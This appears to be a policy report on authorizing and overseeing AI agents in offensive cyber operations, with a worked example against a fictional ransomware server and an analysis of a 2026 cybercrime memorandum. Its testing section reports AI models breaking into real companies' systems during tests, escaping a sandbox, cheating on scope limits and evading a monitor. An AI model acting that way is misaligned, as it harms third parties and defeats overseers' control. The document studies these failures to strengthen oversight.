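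### A complete scope for one server

Suppose a fictional ransomware group, Grey Heron, has stolen patient files from eleven American hospitals and is publishing them on a website. The Secretary wants the website offline while the hospitals warn their patients. Lawyers have agreed that a temporary outage would not be a use of force, and an intelligence officer has found no sign that a government controls the group.

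The Secretary approves the following scope for an agent that runs on Cyber Command's computers:

| Part | Approved limit | How software enforces it |
|---|---|---|
| Target | Grey Heron's website at 203.0.113.25 (an address reserved for examples) | The gate checks the address and the website's digital certificate, which officers recorded on January 11, 2027 |
| Ownership | Server rented by Grey Heron | The gate requires an intelligence officer's confirmation from the past 24 hours |
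| Location | Country A | Two address databases must agree |
| Most severe effect | Website offline for up to 12 hours at a time, four times at most; no reading, copying, changing or deleting data | The agent's only tool for affecting the server stops the web service, and a timer restarts it |
| Spread | One server, no copies of the agent, 200 commands in total | The gate counts every command and blocks other destinations |
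| Expiry | 72 hours, from 02:00 UTC on January 12 to 02:00 UTC on January 15 | The gate refuses commands outside that period, and the timer can't run past its end |
| Systems to avoid | US addresses, hospitals, utilities and the hosting company's own control systems | A blocklist overrides every permission |
| Return to a person | A changed certificate, a target off the list, three blocked commands in an hour, five minutes without contact, or signs of another customer or a government connection | The agent pauses; if no officer answers within 30 minutes, the website restarts and the operation ends |

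The agent still chooses its method and timing. A commander could tighten any limit without going back to the Secretary, for example by allowing two outages instead of four. David and colleagues proved that any series of actions within the narrower limits also satisfies the wider ones if both sets of limits count actions the same way.

### When the server is shared

Grey Heron's website might share its server with the sites of 40 small businesses, including a clinic that takes appointments online. If one web service runs all 41 sites, they all go offline when the agent stops it.

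Every automatic check passes. The address is right, the certificate belongs to Grey Heron's own site and the timer is set for 12 hours. The scope requires the agent to pause if it sees signs of another customer, but it also forbids the agent from reading data on the server, so the agent never sees those signs. If the agent uses all four 12-hour outages, the 40 businesses lose a combined 1,920 hours of service (40 × 48).

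Before the operation starts, officers could reduce the risk by looking up which other websites use the address. Public records show many of them, though not all. The gate could also monitor the known sites from outside and restart the service if they went down along with the target. A tool that stops only Grey Heron's site would be best, if the server's software allows it.

A rule against touching any shared server would be simpler, but Grey Heron could then protect itself by renting space on a server that a clinic also uses. It is better to refer decisions about shared servers to an officer, who can weigh an interruption to the clinic's bookings against the continued publication of patients' files. A person then judges proportionality where the proxy is unreliable.

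### When the server changes owner

The scope handles an ordinary change of owner fairly well. If Grey Heron abandons the server on January 13 and the hosting company rents it to an accountant, the accountant's website will present a different certificate, so the gate will block the next command and alert an officer.

But suppose police in Country A seize the server that day and leave the website running to see who logs in. The address, certificate and location stay the same. The intelligence officer's confirmation of Grey Heron's control, made 20 hours ago, was correct at the time and is still recent enough for the gate. The agent takes the website offline, the group's members stop logging in, and the United States has spoiled a friendly police investigation without breaking any encoded limit.

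With a confirmation every 24 hours, a change of owner could go unnoticed for a full day. Hourly confirmations would cut that to an hour, but they would require about 72 signatures over the operation instead of three, and signing the same old report again adds no protection. Requiring fresh confirmation just before each outage would be more useful and would take at most four signatures. Even then, the officer would know about the seizure only if the police had told a US agency, most likely the FBI, and that agency had passed it on.

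## A published delegation tested: the August 2026 cybercrime memorandum

NSPM-13 is secret, but on August 12, 2026, the White House published a different presidential delegation of power to approve cyber operations. This cybercrime memorandum concerns law enforcement, not military operations. It lets Justice Department and Department of Homeland Security officials approve operations by vetted American companies against foreign criminal groups. It doesn't change what the Secretary of Defense may approve or show how NSPM-13 is worded. But its drafters also had to define what officials approve in advance and what happens when an operation goes too far, so a reader can test how their clauses would work with an AI agent.

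The published text is incomplete because a classified annex governs part of the workflow and the procedure for confirming that a target is a criminal group.

Suppose a company wants an agent to take Grey Heron's website offline. It would need a contract with one of the two departments, and it could get information about the group from other private firms. It would then send a proposal to the National Coordination Center, which runs the program. Two executive directors, one from each department, would consult each other and give the company written approval before it acted.

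### The two directors

The memorandum says the directors "shall be delegated authority" to approve operations, but it doesn't specify who delegates it. The Attorney General and the Secretary of Homeland Security choose the directors, who don't have to be Senate-confirmed officials of the kind 3 U.S.C. 301 covers. Perhaps the two department heads are meant to delegate their own powers.

The directors' authority extends to operations by "personnel of their respective departments." It is debatable whether a contractor's employees count as personnel, and software almost certainly doesn't. The agent would therefore fall under that authority only as a tool of someone the directors had authorized.

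Leonard Bailey, a former head of the Justice Department's cybersecurity unit, stressed that the memorandum creates no new legal authorities (Institute for Security and Technology, *Inside the Presidential Memorandum on Transnational Cyber-Enabled Crime*, 2026). Companies therefore depend on an existing exemption in the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main federal law against hacking. The exemption covers the lawfully authorized activities of law enforcement and intelligence agencies, but no court has squarely decided whether it protects a private company working for one of them (Cooper and Chertoff, *White House Unveils Program to Authorize Private-Sector Cyber Surveillance and Disruption Operations*, 2026).

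Bailey added that companies are protected only while they follow the government's directions with no discretion of their own. That condition is hard to reconcile with using an agent, because agents are used to decide how to proceed. Cooper and Chertoff warn that an agent that bypasses its limits would by definition be operating outside government supervision. A company could therefore lose its protection because of a choice made by its agent rather than by an employee.

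### "Critical Outcomes"

The directors may not approve operations that result in "Critical Outcomes." An action meets that definition if it is likely to cause death or serious injury, or to amount to a use of force or an armed attack under international law.

The directors could easily apply this test to Grey Heron's website, since nobody is likely to die because a page of stolen files is offline for 12 hours. PostQuantum's *The White House Authorized Private Hack-Back* describes a much harder case. Many scams come from guarded compounds in Southeast Asia, and the United Nations reported in 2023 that criminals were forcing at least 120,000 people in Myanmar and about 100,000 in Cambodia to run them. If an agent cut off a compound's internet connection, guards might beat workers who missed their quotas. The agent would detect only that the computers had gone offline. Officials could ask intelligence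 agencies about a known compound beforehand, but not about one the agent had yet to find.

The memorandum doesn't define "likely." If it means more likely than not, the directors could approve an operation with a 40 percent chance of killing someone.

The definition also refers to what an "action" is likely to do, but the bar applies to "operations." This difference matters little if the operation is a single disruption. But suppose an agent takes 100 actions, each with an independent 1 percent chance of seriously injuring someone. No single action is likely to cause a serious injury, yet the chance of at least one is about 63 percent (1 − 0.99^100), having passed 50 percent at the 69th action. The directors should therefore apply the test to everything the agent may do under one approval, which they can do only if the approval caps the number of actions or machines.

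Cooper and Chertoff note that the memorandum doesn't specify whether a more senior official could approve an operation above the threshold or whether such operations are forbidden. It also sets no standard for serious harm below the threshold. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy asks how officials will weigh lost data, or disruptions that spread through shared cloud services. A clinic that shared Grey Heron's server could lose its appointment records without the operation causing a Critical Outcome.

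### Systems the agent finds after approval

The directors must review every "cyber operations package" and give written approval and direction before the company acts. The memorandum doesn't define the term, but Cooper and Chertoff think it probably means a proposal that identifies the targets and procedures.

Suppose the directors approve a package against Grey Heron, and the agent then finds a backup server in Country B. A company could argue that the approval covers the backup because the memorandum authorizes operations against criminal organizations and does not require a list of machines. A package could describe its target as "any server on which Grey Heron publishes stolen files."

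The case against the company is that the directors must review the package, and they can't review a machine nobody has found. If the backup turned out to belong to an American, the problem would be worse, because the company would need to get any required court order before the directors approved the operation.

As with the Secretary's approvals, a package that names one server shouldn't cover its backup. A package that expressly describes a class of servers might cover the backup, provided the lawyers and the other agencies reviewed the whole class.

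Roberto Baldoni, the first head of Italy's national cybersecurity agency, supports the memorandum and makes a similar distinction. He writes for CEPA that the arrangement keeps authority and accountability public while using private companies' abilities. He would let defensive agents take limited actions approved in advance, such as blocking connections, at machine speed. But he argues that entering an adversary's or a third country's systems requires government authorization.

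Companies will nevertheless have good reasons to ask for broad packages. CSIS's *The Presidential Memo on Combating Transnational Cybercrime* warns that working out a criminal group's links to a government could take months, by which time the chance to act may have passed. Nick Leiserson of the Institute for Security and Technology doubts that the program can increase the number of operations while keeping companies from disrupting other agencies' work. One broad package would save a company from waiting for each new server, but only by skipping the time-consuming checks.

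### An excess that lasts five seconds

A company that "discovers" activity beyond the approved parameters must cease the operation, carry out minimization procedures and immediately notify the National Coordination Center, which notifies the Justice Department. (In surveillance law, minimization means limiting what the government keeps and shares about Americans. It wouldn't restore a disabled server.)

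Suppose the agent takes the wrong website offline at 02:00:00, detects the mistake and restarts the site at 02:00:05. An analyst at the company sees this in the log at 09:00. On the most natural reading, the company discovers the excess only then, about seven hours after it ended. The company can still stop the rest of the operation, but the agent may have made the same mistake many times overnight.

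The clause sets a deadline for reporting an excess but not for discovering one. A company that read its logs once a week would comply as fully as one that read them every hour, and would have less to report. A drafter could close this gap by starting the reporting period when the company's systems record the excess, even if no one has read the record. That wouldn't catch every mistake, because an agent that wrongly concluded that a server belonged to Grey Heron would record a success.

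Devin Lynch, a former director for cyber policy at the Office of the National Cyber Director, makes a broader objection in an article for Aspen Digital. The company has to notice when it has gone too far, stop, clean up and report itself, and Lynch argues that a signature at the start does not replace oversight while the operation is running. This is a fair criticism of the published clause, though the operating procedures could still require a federal officer to watch the agent's activity directly.

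Oddly, the text requires less of a company when the danger is greater. If the company reasonably believes that an approved operation "may" result in a Critical Outcome, it must notify the center immediately, but this clause doesn't require it to stop. The agent could continue while officials read the notice. It is also unclear when a company counts as believing something that only its agent has seen. If the agent's log mentions a patient monitor and nobody reads the entry, the company could say it had no such belief. The agent should therefore pause automatically at any sign of medical equipment.

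PostQuantum points out that all three of the memorandum's examples of an excess involve Americans or systems in the United States. These are only examples, so a company that exceeded its parameters on a Dutch server would also have to stop and report. But nothing in the public text requires anyone to tell the server's owner or repair the damage. If the agent harmed a foreign clinic while staying within its parameters, the duty to stop and report wouldn't apply.

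### The bond

The operating procedures must allow the two departments to require a bond or escrow of at least $1 million, which a company forfeits if it breaks its contract. The departments can choose not to require one, although the Center for Cybersecurity Policy describes the bond as compulsory.

Lynch compares the program's bond to those the Continental Congress required in 1776 from privateers, private shipowners licensed by the government to capture enemy vessels. Those bonds were $5,000, or $10,000 for larger ships. He argues that an ordinary contractor's bond guarantees that the government gets what it paid for, while a privateer's bond is meant to control how a private party uses force. In his view, a government that needs such a bond is treating companies as license holders instead of agents under its supervision.

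Crowell & Moring's *License to Hack* (2026) warns that using AI agents makes it more likely that a company will exceed its parameters and lose the bond "at machine speed." That risk gives companies a reason to test their agents carefully, but a fixed sum is a poor deterrent against repeated errors. If an agent broke the contract 100 times in an hour, the company would lose its $1 million bond at the first breach and have none left to lose for the other 99. The bond could also make a company slower to look for breaches, since finding one might cost it $1 million.

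A drafter could reduce these problems by requiring a larger bond when an agent may affect more machines, and by taking less of it from a company that promptly reports an excess. The drafter would also need to specify who receives the money. The memorandum doesn't direct any of it to the owners of damaged systems.

### The automation clause

The National Coordination Center must "utilize automation to streamline Program elements wherever appropriate." Crowell & Moring correctly treats this as encouragement of automation, but it is addressed to the government center that manages the program. It most naturally covers paperwork, such as sorting proposals and checking them against other agencies' operations. It doesn't authorize a company to let an AI agent choose targets.

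It also does not let software approve a package. The center must automate in keeping with the memorandum's other requirements, including that the directors review every package. An AI system could summarize a proposal for them, but they might then see only the risks the summary mentioned.

The number of packages could make the review superficial. If ten companies each used AI to prepare five packages a day, the directors would receive 50. Someone who did nothing else for eight hours would have less than ten minutes for each. The PostQuantum article gives a firsthand account of approval systems in banking and sanctions screening declining in this way, with the review surviving "in name." It recommends that the procedures specify which judgments no one may delegate and what the directors must personally read, and that someone outside the center measure the quality of approvals.

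### Whether the memorandum allows agents

The memorandum never mentions AI. Just Security's *AI-Cyber Operations*, by a researcher at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, observes that the memorandum doesn't exclude operations by AI agents. The article proposes eight safeguards in case companies use agents, including realistic testing, approval of each AI system by senior officials, tamper-proof logs and a narrower set of targets than the program otherwise allows.

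The administration's general answer to critics is that the government remains in charge. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Expands Capabilities to Combat Transnational Cyber-Enabled Crime* (2026) describes "limited" operations under the government's direction, control and authority. Even PostQuantum, which strongly opposes the program, accepts this as a good answer to the charge of vigilantism, because a hacked company still can't retaliate on its own.

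The answer is much weaker for an agent that finds its own targets, because the decisions that worry critics come after the approval.

The text's silence on such agents is therefore weak evidence that companies may use them. The memorandum requires procedures that ensure the government's "complete oversight and control" of a company's performance. An agent with a fixed target and a working stop control could plausibly meet that standard. An agent that chose servers in new countries overnight probably could not, unless officials had approved a narrow description of those servers and could intervene before it acted.

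### The missing procedures

The directors had 60 days, until October 11, to establish operating procedures with the Homeland Security Council. No procedures appear to have become public by early December, though they may exist, because the memorandum doesn't require the directors to publish them. But on October 15, four days after the deadline, DiMolfetta (2026), in *US moves to staff leaders for industry-partnered offensive cyber program*, reported that the administration was still laying the groundwork for the program and had not resolved how to pay companies or protect them.

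It is therefore unknown whether the procedures cover AI agents, or whether a package may include systems that an agent finds later. A company that wants to use an AI agent should get both points settled in its contract and in the written approval for each operation.

The companies best able to work at scale may still decline to take part. Bailey (2026), in *The Clear, the Muddy, and the Insoluble*, argues that their executives are unlikely to accept such poorly defined legal and operational risks. Researchers at CSIS, who view the program more favorably, suggest starting with a pilot, such as seizing criminals' cryptocurrency wallets, and want the government to give companies a list of permitted targets. If that list named only criminal groups, an agent would still have to decide which servers belonged to them.

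The directors' first status report is due by February 8, 2027. It goes to the President's homeland security adviser and the National Cyber Director, and the memorandum doesn't require them to share it with Congress or the public.

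## Test whether the agent stays within its limits

Encoded limits reduce the damage an agent can do, but an official who signs a delegation also needs to know how often the agent would try to exceed those limits. AI companies got some unplanned evidence on this in 2026, when models they were testing broke into real organizations' systems.

### Four incidents in Anthropic's tests

In September 2026, Anthropic published an assessment of four such incidents. In each, a Claude model was doing a capture-the-flag exercise, in which a player breaks into a target machine to find a hidden piece of information. The models were told they had no internet access, but a configuration mistake in the test environment had left them connected. As is normal for these tests, Anthropic had turned off the safeguards that stop its public models from helping with cyberattacks. Each run lasted about 10 to 34 hours.

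Claude Mythos 5 caused the most serious incident. It uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the public repository from which most Python software is installed. Fifteen outside systems installed the package, and the model used login details leaked by one of them to enter a security company's live database.

Claude Opus 4.7 couldn't find the hidden information on its assigned target, so it searched for anything else that belonged to the fictional company. It found a real company with a nearly identical name, downloaded its user records and deleted an account. In its written reasoning, the model identified the company as real but treated it as part of the exercise.

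The other two models lost access to their targets. An internal research model's target shut down automatically after 24 hours, and the model searched for it. The model concluded that the whole internet was a replica built for the exercise, broke into a neighboring system and stopped only when it recognized a real company's name. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 accidentally made its target unreachable and tried to quit, but the quit command didn't work. It tried to quit seven more times, and between those attempts it broke into a third party's machine.

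Anthropic had at first described the incidents as closer to operational failures. After further experiments, it concluded that the models had been reckless, meaning they kept pursuing the task even when this could do harm. Their reasoning was also biased toward continuing. When researchers showed separate copies of Mythos 5 the evidence from its incident one piece at a time, the copies judged 79 percent of it to come from real systems. During the incident, the model had clearly drawn that conclusion at only 1 percent of its actions.

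Anthropic found no attempt to hide evidence and no goal beyond the assigned task. That is useful to a commander, because an honest log at least shows what went wrong. METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents*, a catalog by an independent evaluator, gives similar but less comforting evidence. It includes 25 incidents that combined overreach with deception, though in none did an agent effectively disable monitors or erase evidence from its logs. (An agent that did this well might never have made it into the catalog.)

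A log of one good outcome can also give a false impression that an agent respects its limits. The internal research model stopped by itself in one episode, but when Anthropic reran the episode from that point, the model stopped within ten actions in only 5.5 percent of the reruns.

The best defense of the models is that none of their instructions stated which systems were in scope. A military agent would have an approved scope, and Anthropic's experiments suggest that stating it in the instructions would help. Mythos 5 stopped 90 percent of the time when the last thing it had read was a reminder to touch only the named systems, but only 40 percent of the time when it had taken three more steps since the reminder. An agent that reads its scope at the start of a 72-hour operation will take far more than three steps, which is another reason to enforce the limits with a separate gate.

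### Similar cases at Meta, Google and OpenAI

Meta confirmed in August that its Muse Spark model had exploited a vulnerability in another company's systems during a test. ABC7 San Francisco's *Meta says AI model hacked into another company's systems during cybersecurity testing* (2026) adds that, according to The Information, the model changed the company's internal system.

Google confirmed in September that its Gemini model had entered three companies' systems during a security test in May. *Google is the latest AI lab with a security testing mishap* (Sabin, 2026) reports that the fictional company in the test had the same name as a real one. Gemini guessed passwords in one case and found login details in a public repository in the other two. It stopped once it determined that the companies were real.

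Xinhua's *Google's Gemini hacks 3 real companies in security test* (2026) reported that Google said the incidents caused no damage and that it didn't consider them misalignment. Google may be right about misalignment, since Gemini apparently mistook the companies for authorized targets. But Anthropic first described its own incidents in a similar way, then changed its mind after running experiments.

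These cases are not fully independent. The same testing firm, Irregular, ran the Meta and Google tests, and it attributed both companies' incidents to the same problems that had affected other labs' models. The cases show that several companies' models behave badly in one kind of faulty test, but not how often this would happen elsewhere.

Two other incidents can't be explained by an accidental internet connection. The UK AI Security Institute, a government testing body, deliberately gave Mythos 5 internet access, and the model took a series of unauthorized actions, according to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). In July, OpenAI disclosed that several of its models had broken out of an isolated test environment. Over several days, the agents used an unauthorized message board to coordinate a hack of Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models (METR, *Brief independent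 investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, 2026). An official who plans to release several copies of an agent should therefore test them together as well as individually.

### Cheating and leaving the scope

Incidents show what can happen, but not how often. The most recent source for rates is Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which the security startup launched in December 2026. One of its tests measures the share of runs in which agents cheat on ordinary tasks, averaged over 25 scenarios. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports results ranging from 0.8 percent for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra to 62.8 percent for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash.

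Gray Swan's figures on cheating don't predict how often a military agent would disable the wrong server, and the true rate could be higher or lower. An agent could cheat without touching an unapproved machine, for example by altering the check that confirms a server is offline. It could also leave its approved scope without cheating, as Opus 4.7 did when it attacked a company that it mistook for its target.

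The two do overlap, because Gray Swan counts crossing a forbidden boundary as cheating. In one of its examples, an agent asked to free up space in shared storage deleted a large file that another team was still using and didn't report it. An agent that treated a clinic's records the same way would cause the collateral effects that planners try to avoid. In *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems*, Cawley (2026) quotes the view that such behavior signals worse trouble when more is at stake. This is plausible, but nobody has shown how closely the two rates correlate.

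The UK AI Security Institute's cyber tests are closer to the military problem. The institute counts a model as cheating if it goes outside the stated scope or does something the rules explicitly prohibit. All five leading models it tested cheated, and when testers asked about it afterward, the models called their conduct wrong less than half the time (The Next Web's *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*). According to The Decoder, one of them, GPT-5.6 Sol, raised concerns about prohibited actions and then took them anyway, so an agent may break its limits even when it can state them.

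The wording of an agent's instructions greatly affects whether it follows them. Kouremetis (2026), in *Every Model Cheats*, gave 22 models 23 offensive cyber tasks under three sets of instructions. A detailed ban on cheating, with a warning that it meant failure, cut cheating from 33.0 to 8.5 percent, but four of the models cheated more. Much of the cheating was looking up published solutions, which would be harmless in a real operation.

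The result also depends on how thoroughly the auditor checks. An earlier audit by NIST, the US standards agency, found cheating in only 0.3 percent of the logs it examined from Cybench, a set of cyber tasks. NIST cautioned that its tool may have missed some cases. An official who hears that an agent has a low failure rate should ask who read the logs and what they counted as a failure.

### How many clean runs are enough

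Small risks add up over many operations, as they did over the 100 actions in the cybercrime example. If an agent exceeded its scope in 0.8 percent of operations, a rate borrowed from Gray Swan's lowest figure only for illustration, the chance of at least one failure in 100 independent operations would be about 55 percent (1 − 0.992^100).

Testers can use the same reasoning to set an upper limit on an agent's failure rate from its test results. If an agent failed 1 percent of the time, the chance of seeing *n* clean runs and no failures would be 0.99^*n*, which drops below 5 percent at 299 runs. After about 300 clean runs, testers can therefore say with 95 percent confidence that the failure rate is below 1 percent.

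| Failure rate per operation | At least one failure in 10 operations | At least one failure in 100 operations | Clean runs needed to show that the rate is lower |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1% | 10% | 2,995 |
| 0.8% | 8% | 55% | 373 |
| 1% | 10% | 63% | 299 |
| 8% | 57% | More than 99.9% | 36 |

Showing a failure rate below 1 percent takes 299 runs if the agent never fails and 473 if it fails once. If testers fix the agent after a failure, they have to restart the count, because the repaired agent is a different one.

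A failure rate just below 1 percent may still be too high. If the Secretary wants no more than a 5 percent chance of any failure in 100 operations, the rate has to be about 0.05 percent or less, and testers would need roughly 5,840 runs without a failure to show that. At 10 hours a run, the shortest length in Anthropic's incidents, the testing would take 58,400 hours. Testers could do many runs at once, but a person or a program would have to check every log.

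Public benchmarks are much smaller than this. Faisal reports that Gray Swan repeated each variant of its 25 scenarios five times. If each scenario had one variant, that makes 125 runs per model, and 0.8 percent is a single bad run. A true rate as high as 3.7 percent would still be consistent with one failure in 125. (Not every published score fits a total of 125, so the real number of runs was probably somewhat larger.)

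All of these calculations assume that runs are independent, but the 2026 incidents suggest that they often aren't. Opus 4.7 attacked the same wrong company in all four runs of its exercise. Three hundred runs against one simulated server mostly show how the agent treats that server. In operations, failures could cluster in the same way, with none for months and then the same mistake by every copy of the agent on an unfamiliar kind of network.

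### Why an operation differs from a test

An agent may realize that it's being tested. In Anthropic's simulated version of the Mythos 5 incident, the newer models Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1 took severely harmful actions in 31 and 33 percent of runs, compared with 82 percent for Mythos 5. The newer models did so only after correctly stating that their surroundings were simulated, so they might behave better in a real operation than they did in the test.

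It might also be worse, since Anthropic warns that models may learn to recognize tests and behave well only during them. A military agent that has practiced for months on an isolated range may also make the opposite mistake and treat a hospital's real network as another exercise, much as the internal research model mistook the internet for a replica.

Real targets also disappear. Hackers often abandon servers, so an agent sent after Grey Heron's website would often have no way to succeed within its scope. In three of the four incidents, the trouble started after the model had lost its target or failed to find what it was looking for there. Tests that always contain a solution don't measure what an agent does in that situation. Anthropic admitted that it had never tested a cyber exercise that mixed signs of simulation and reality and had no solution in scope, and has since added one.

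Commercial safeguards can't be used to keep an offensive agent within its limits, because they would also block the operations it is meant to carry out. Anthropic found that the cyber safeguards on its public models would have blocked all three of the incidents it studied in depth. The block would have come within the first few pages of text, probably because the instructions described an offensive exercise.

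### What a release test should establish

Testers should use exactly the setup the command will use, including the model version, tools, instructions and gate, because small changes can matter. Anthropic trained two versions of Mythos 5, one with exercises that taught the model to accept failure when something legitimately blocked its task. It released the other version, which employees found more usable and which had scored only slightly worse on alignment tests. Anthropic now calls leaving out those exercises a mistake. If Cyber Command swaps models, as it plans to, testers should restart the count of clean runs from zero.

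Most of the runs should be hard cases. For the Grey Heron operation, testers could have the police seize the server, a clinic start using it, or an innocent company appear with a similar name. They could also remove the target and see whether the agent stops.

The agent and the gate need separate tests. Suppose the agent tries to leave its scope in 8 percent of operations, and the gate misses 1 in 100 attempts. If the agent tries once in each of those operations, it gets out in 0.08 percent of all operations. If it tries ten different ways, the figure rises to nearly 0.8 percent. Repeated attempts are a realistic worry, because Mythos 5 often tried to get around blocks when Anthropic replayed its incident with a blocking program. Testers should therefore record blocked attempts as well as successful ones.

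Graders should judge the agent by its actions. One of Anthropic's monitoring programs flagged only about 1 percent of Mythos 5's actions, because the model's written reasoning led the program to treat everything as simulated. Without that reasoning, the program flagged about 50 percent.

The agent also needs a working way to end an impossible task. The early version of Opus 4.6 was inclined to quit but couldn't. Anthropic gave the internal research model a command for ending an impossible task and promised no penalty for using it. In every rerun, the model then gave up within four turns of discovering that its target was down. This may take the least effort of any safety measure in the 2026 evidence.

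Finally, the test itself needs to be contained. If an Army agent escaped from a badly isolated range and disabled a foreign company's server, the United States would have carried out an offensive operation that nobody had approved. Sabin reported, citing a person familiar with the matter, that the AI labs and Irregular had not fully agreed on test procedures and safeguards, which suggests how this can happen. An official should ask for a written statement of who checks the range's connections and who can shut it down.

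### Official test methods and legal review

Besides the update to Directive 3000.09, NSPM-11 ordered standard methods for testing AI systems. The White House gave the Secretary, acting through the NSA director, and the Director of National Intelligence 120 days, until October 3, to submit the methods. The President's science adviser and the National Cyber Director receive them and review them before any publication.

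It's unclear whether the officials met that deadline. They could have met it without the public knowing, because the memorandum calls for publication only "where appropriate" and allows classified versions. It also calls for a plan that should include an AI test range for national security uses, if Congress provides the money. Someone drafting a delegation should ask for the methods by name and, if they don't exist yet, attach a test plan to the delegation.

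The test methods need scrutiny because the NSA director also commands Cyber Command, so the same officer would be responsible for the tests and for many of the agents. They also need scrutiny because NSPM-11 defines robustness as maintaining performance in varied circumstances, including outside intended operating conditions. An agent that lost its target but found another way to finish the job might score well under that definition. The methods should define performance so that stopping counts as success when the agent has no other option within its scope.

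The other official check is the legal review of new weapons, including cyber weapons. But the Defense Department's law of war manual notes that not every cyber capability is a weapon. Military lawyers may therefore conclude that an agent that takes websites offline for 12 hours needs no weapons review, even if they review each operation that uses it.

In a weapons review, lawyers mainly assess whether a weapon is unlawful in itself, for example because nobody can direct it at a specific target. An agent that hits the right server 99 times out of 100 would probably pass, since ordinary weapons miss more often than that. The review therefore can't replace a test of how often the agent exceeds its scope. The lawyers also need the results of that test, because reading an agent's instructions isn't enough to judge whether it can be controlled. The military generally doesn't publish these reviews,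 so outsiders can't tell how it has handled AI agents.

### Whether people would do better

Supporters of AI agents can fairly point out that human operators make mistakes too. People created the conditions for most of the 2026 incidents by leaving tests connected to the internet and giving a fictional company the name of a real one. Operators get tired, misread addresses and take shortcuts under pressure. If an agent exceeded its scope in 0.5 percent of operations and people did so in 1 percent, using people instead would double the rate of these mistakes.

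No published figure shows how often US cyber operators exceed their approved scope. Cyber Command's count of more than 8,000 missions in 2025 doesn't include that rate. Without it, the fact that people also make mistakes gives an official no reason to prefer human operators or AI agents.

A fair comparison would give human teams and agents the same approved scopes on the same test range, with graders who don't know which is which. It would record attempts to leave the scope, the number of machines affected, the severity of the harm and the time before anyone reported it. Using realistic operations would take too long. Testers would need about 4,700 runs per group to have an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference between failure rates of 1 percent and 0.5 percent, and no command can spare its operators for that. With hard cases in which people fail 20 percent of the time and agents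 10 percent, about 200 runs per group would be enough.

The official would then have to account for the number of operations. If people carry out 100 operations a year and fail in 1 percent of them, they fail once a year. An agent with half that failure rate would fail five times if it carried out 1,000 operations a year.

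## Supervise an operation faster than people can review

An agent that does well in tests will still make some mistakes in operations, so someone has to supervise it. A supervisor can approve every action beforehand, approve only some, watch the agent and stop it when something looks wrong, or review the record afterward.

The table compares these options for an agent that can take one consequential action every ten seconds, or 360 an hour. It assumes one supervisor, who needs two minutes to judge each action.

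| Supervision | How fast the agent can work | Which mistakes get through |
|---|---|---|
| Approve every action | 30 actions an hour | Those the supervisor wrongly approves |
| Approve some actions | Nearly full speed, if few need approval | Those, plus any in the actions nobody checks |
| Watch and stop | 360 an hour | Everything the agent finishes before the stop takes effect |
| Review afterward | 360 an hour | Everything, until someone finds it |

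### Twelve reviewers for one agent

A reviewer who spends two minutes on each action can check 30 an hour, so checking all 360 actions the agent takes in an hour requires 12 reviewers. With only one reviewer, either the agent slows to a twelfth of its speed or 11 of every 12 actions go unchecked.

Twelve reviewers is also the minimum. An operation that runs around the clock would need 36 people a day on eight-hour shifts. An agent's requests come in bursts, so 12 reviewers with no time to spare would never clear a backlog. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) calls it impossible "by construction" to approve each action of an agent on a long task. That is slightly too strong, since the agent can wait for each approval, but waiting loses most of the operation's speed.

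Reviewers could work faster than this. In an experiment reported in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026), the median decision took between 16 and 39 seconds, depending on what the reviewer saw. At 16 seconds per decision, two people could keep up with the agent, but the reviewers who worked at that pace approved more than half of the requests they should have refused.

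### How readily people approve

Hossain and colleagues recruited 80 volunteers through social media and had each approve or deny 12 requests from an AI agent doing office work. Half of the requests broke a restriction the user had set, but many of these looked harmless by themselves. For example, the agent might fill a file with data the user wanted kept private, then later ask to send the file to an approved auditor.

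Each volunteer used one of four screens. The last column of the table shows what the study's median times would mean for the agent above if every decision took that long.

| What the screen showed | Unsafe requests approved | Legitimate requests approved | Median time | Reviewers for 360 actions an hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 seconds | 2 |
| The exact details of the action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 seconds | 3 |
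| Those details, the user's restrictions and a log of earlier steps | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 seconds | 4 |
| The same information, arranged to show the combined consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 seconds | 4 |

More information clearly helped, although the difference between the last two screens could be chance. People with the best screen still approved about a quarter of the unsafe requests and refused about one in seven legitimate ones. At 360 mostly legitimate actions an hour, reviewers refusing at that rate would block around 50 useful actions every hour.

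The volunteers were unpaid and had nothing at stake, so officers might do better. But half of the requests in the study were unsafe, and an officer who sees one bad request in a thousand has much less reason to expect one.

Automation bias is the tendency to trust automated output too much and to discount evidence against it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes a randomized experiment in which 2,784 people checked labels that an AI system had suggested. They were less likely to correct the system's errors when doing so took extra effort. Refusing an agent's request usually takes more effort than approving it, because the officer then has to work out what the agent should do instead.

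The evidence of automation bias is weaker for experts. The *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counted nine studies that found the bias and four that didn't. Five of the nine used paid online workers on tasks they had no knowledge of or stake in. All four studies that found no bias tested experts on their own kind of work, and three other studies that tested experts this way found only weak signs of bias. A trained cyber officer should therefore be a better check than a volunteer from social media.

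But expertise helps only if the reviewer can follow the work. The Cipher Brief's opinion article cites Microsoft's "digital escort" program, which ProPublica reported on in 2025. Engineers in China maintained US government cloud systems through escorts in the United States, who entered the engineers' changes, often without understanding them. An officer could be in much the same position when reviewing analysis that took an agent two days and would have taken a person six months.

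Trained operators have also failed for lack of time. Americans for Responsible Innovation, an AI policy group, describes two cases from the Iraq war in which the Army's Patriot air defense system fired on friendly aircraft. In the first, the operator had less than ten seconds before the missile hit a Tornado jet. The Army then kept launchers on standby so that they couldn't fire until a person took a deliberate step. In the second, an officer ordered the launchers to ready status, meaning only to prepare them and not knowing that this order was the step that allowed them to fire. The system then fired automatically.

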